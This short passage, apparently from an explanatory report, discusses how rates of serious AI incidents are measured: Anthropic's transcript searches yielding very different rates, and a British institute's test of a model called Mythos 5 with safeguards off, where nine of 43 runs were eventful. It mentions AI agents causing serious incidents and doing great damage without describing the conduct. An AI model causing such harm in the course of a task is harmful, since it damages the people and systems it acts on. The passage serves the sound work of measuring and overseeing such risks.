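The measured rate of serious incidents depends heavily on which transcripts are searched. Anthropic first found three incidents in about 141,000 transcripts of security tests, or one in 47,000. It had missed a group of transcripts that contained a fourth. It then searched about 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found no others of similar severity, so the rate was four in 481 million, or about one in 120 million. The second rate is more than 2,500 times lower, mainly because the larger search included many transcripts in which a serious incident was unlikely.

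The British test of Mythos 5 gives a more useful figure because the institute counted the 34 uneventful runs as well as the nine others. Those nine were 21% of the total, but with so few runs the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 11% to 35%. The figure applies to one model doing one kind of task with internet access and its safeguards turned off. To learn how often weak agents do great damage, a regulator would need the same kind of count for ordinary deployments, including the days when nothing went wrong.
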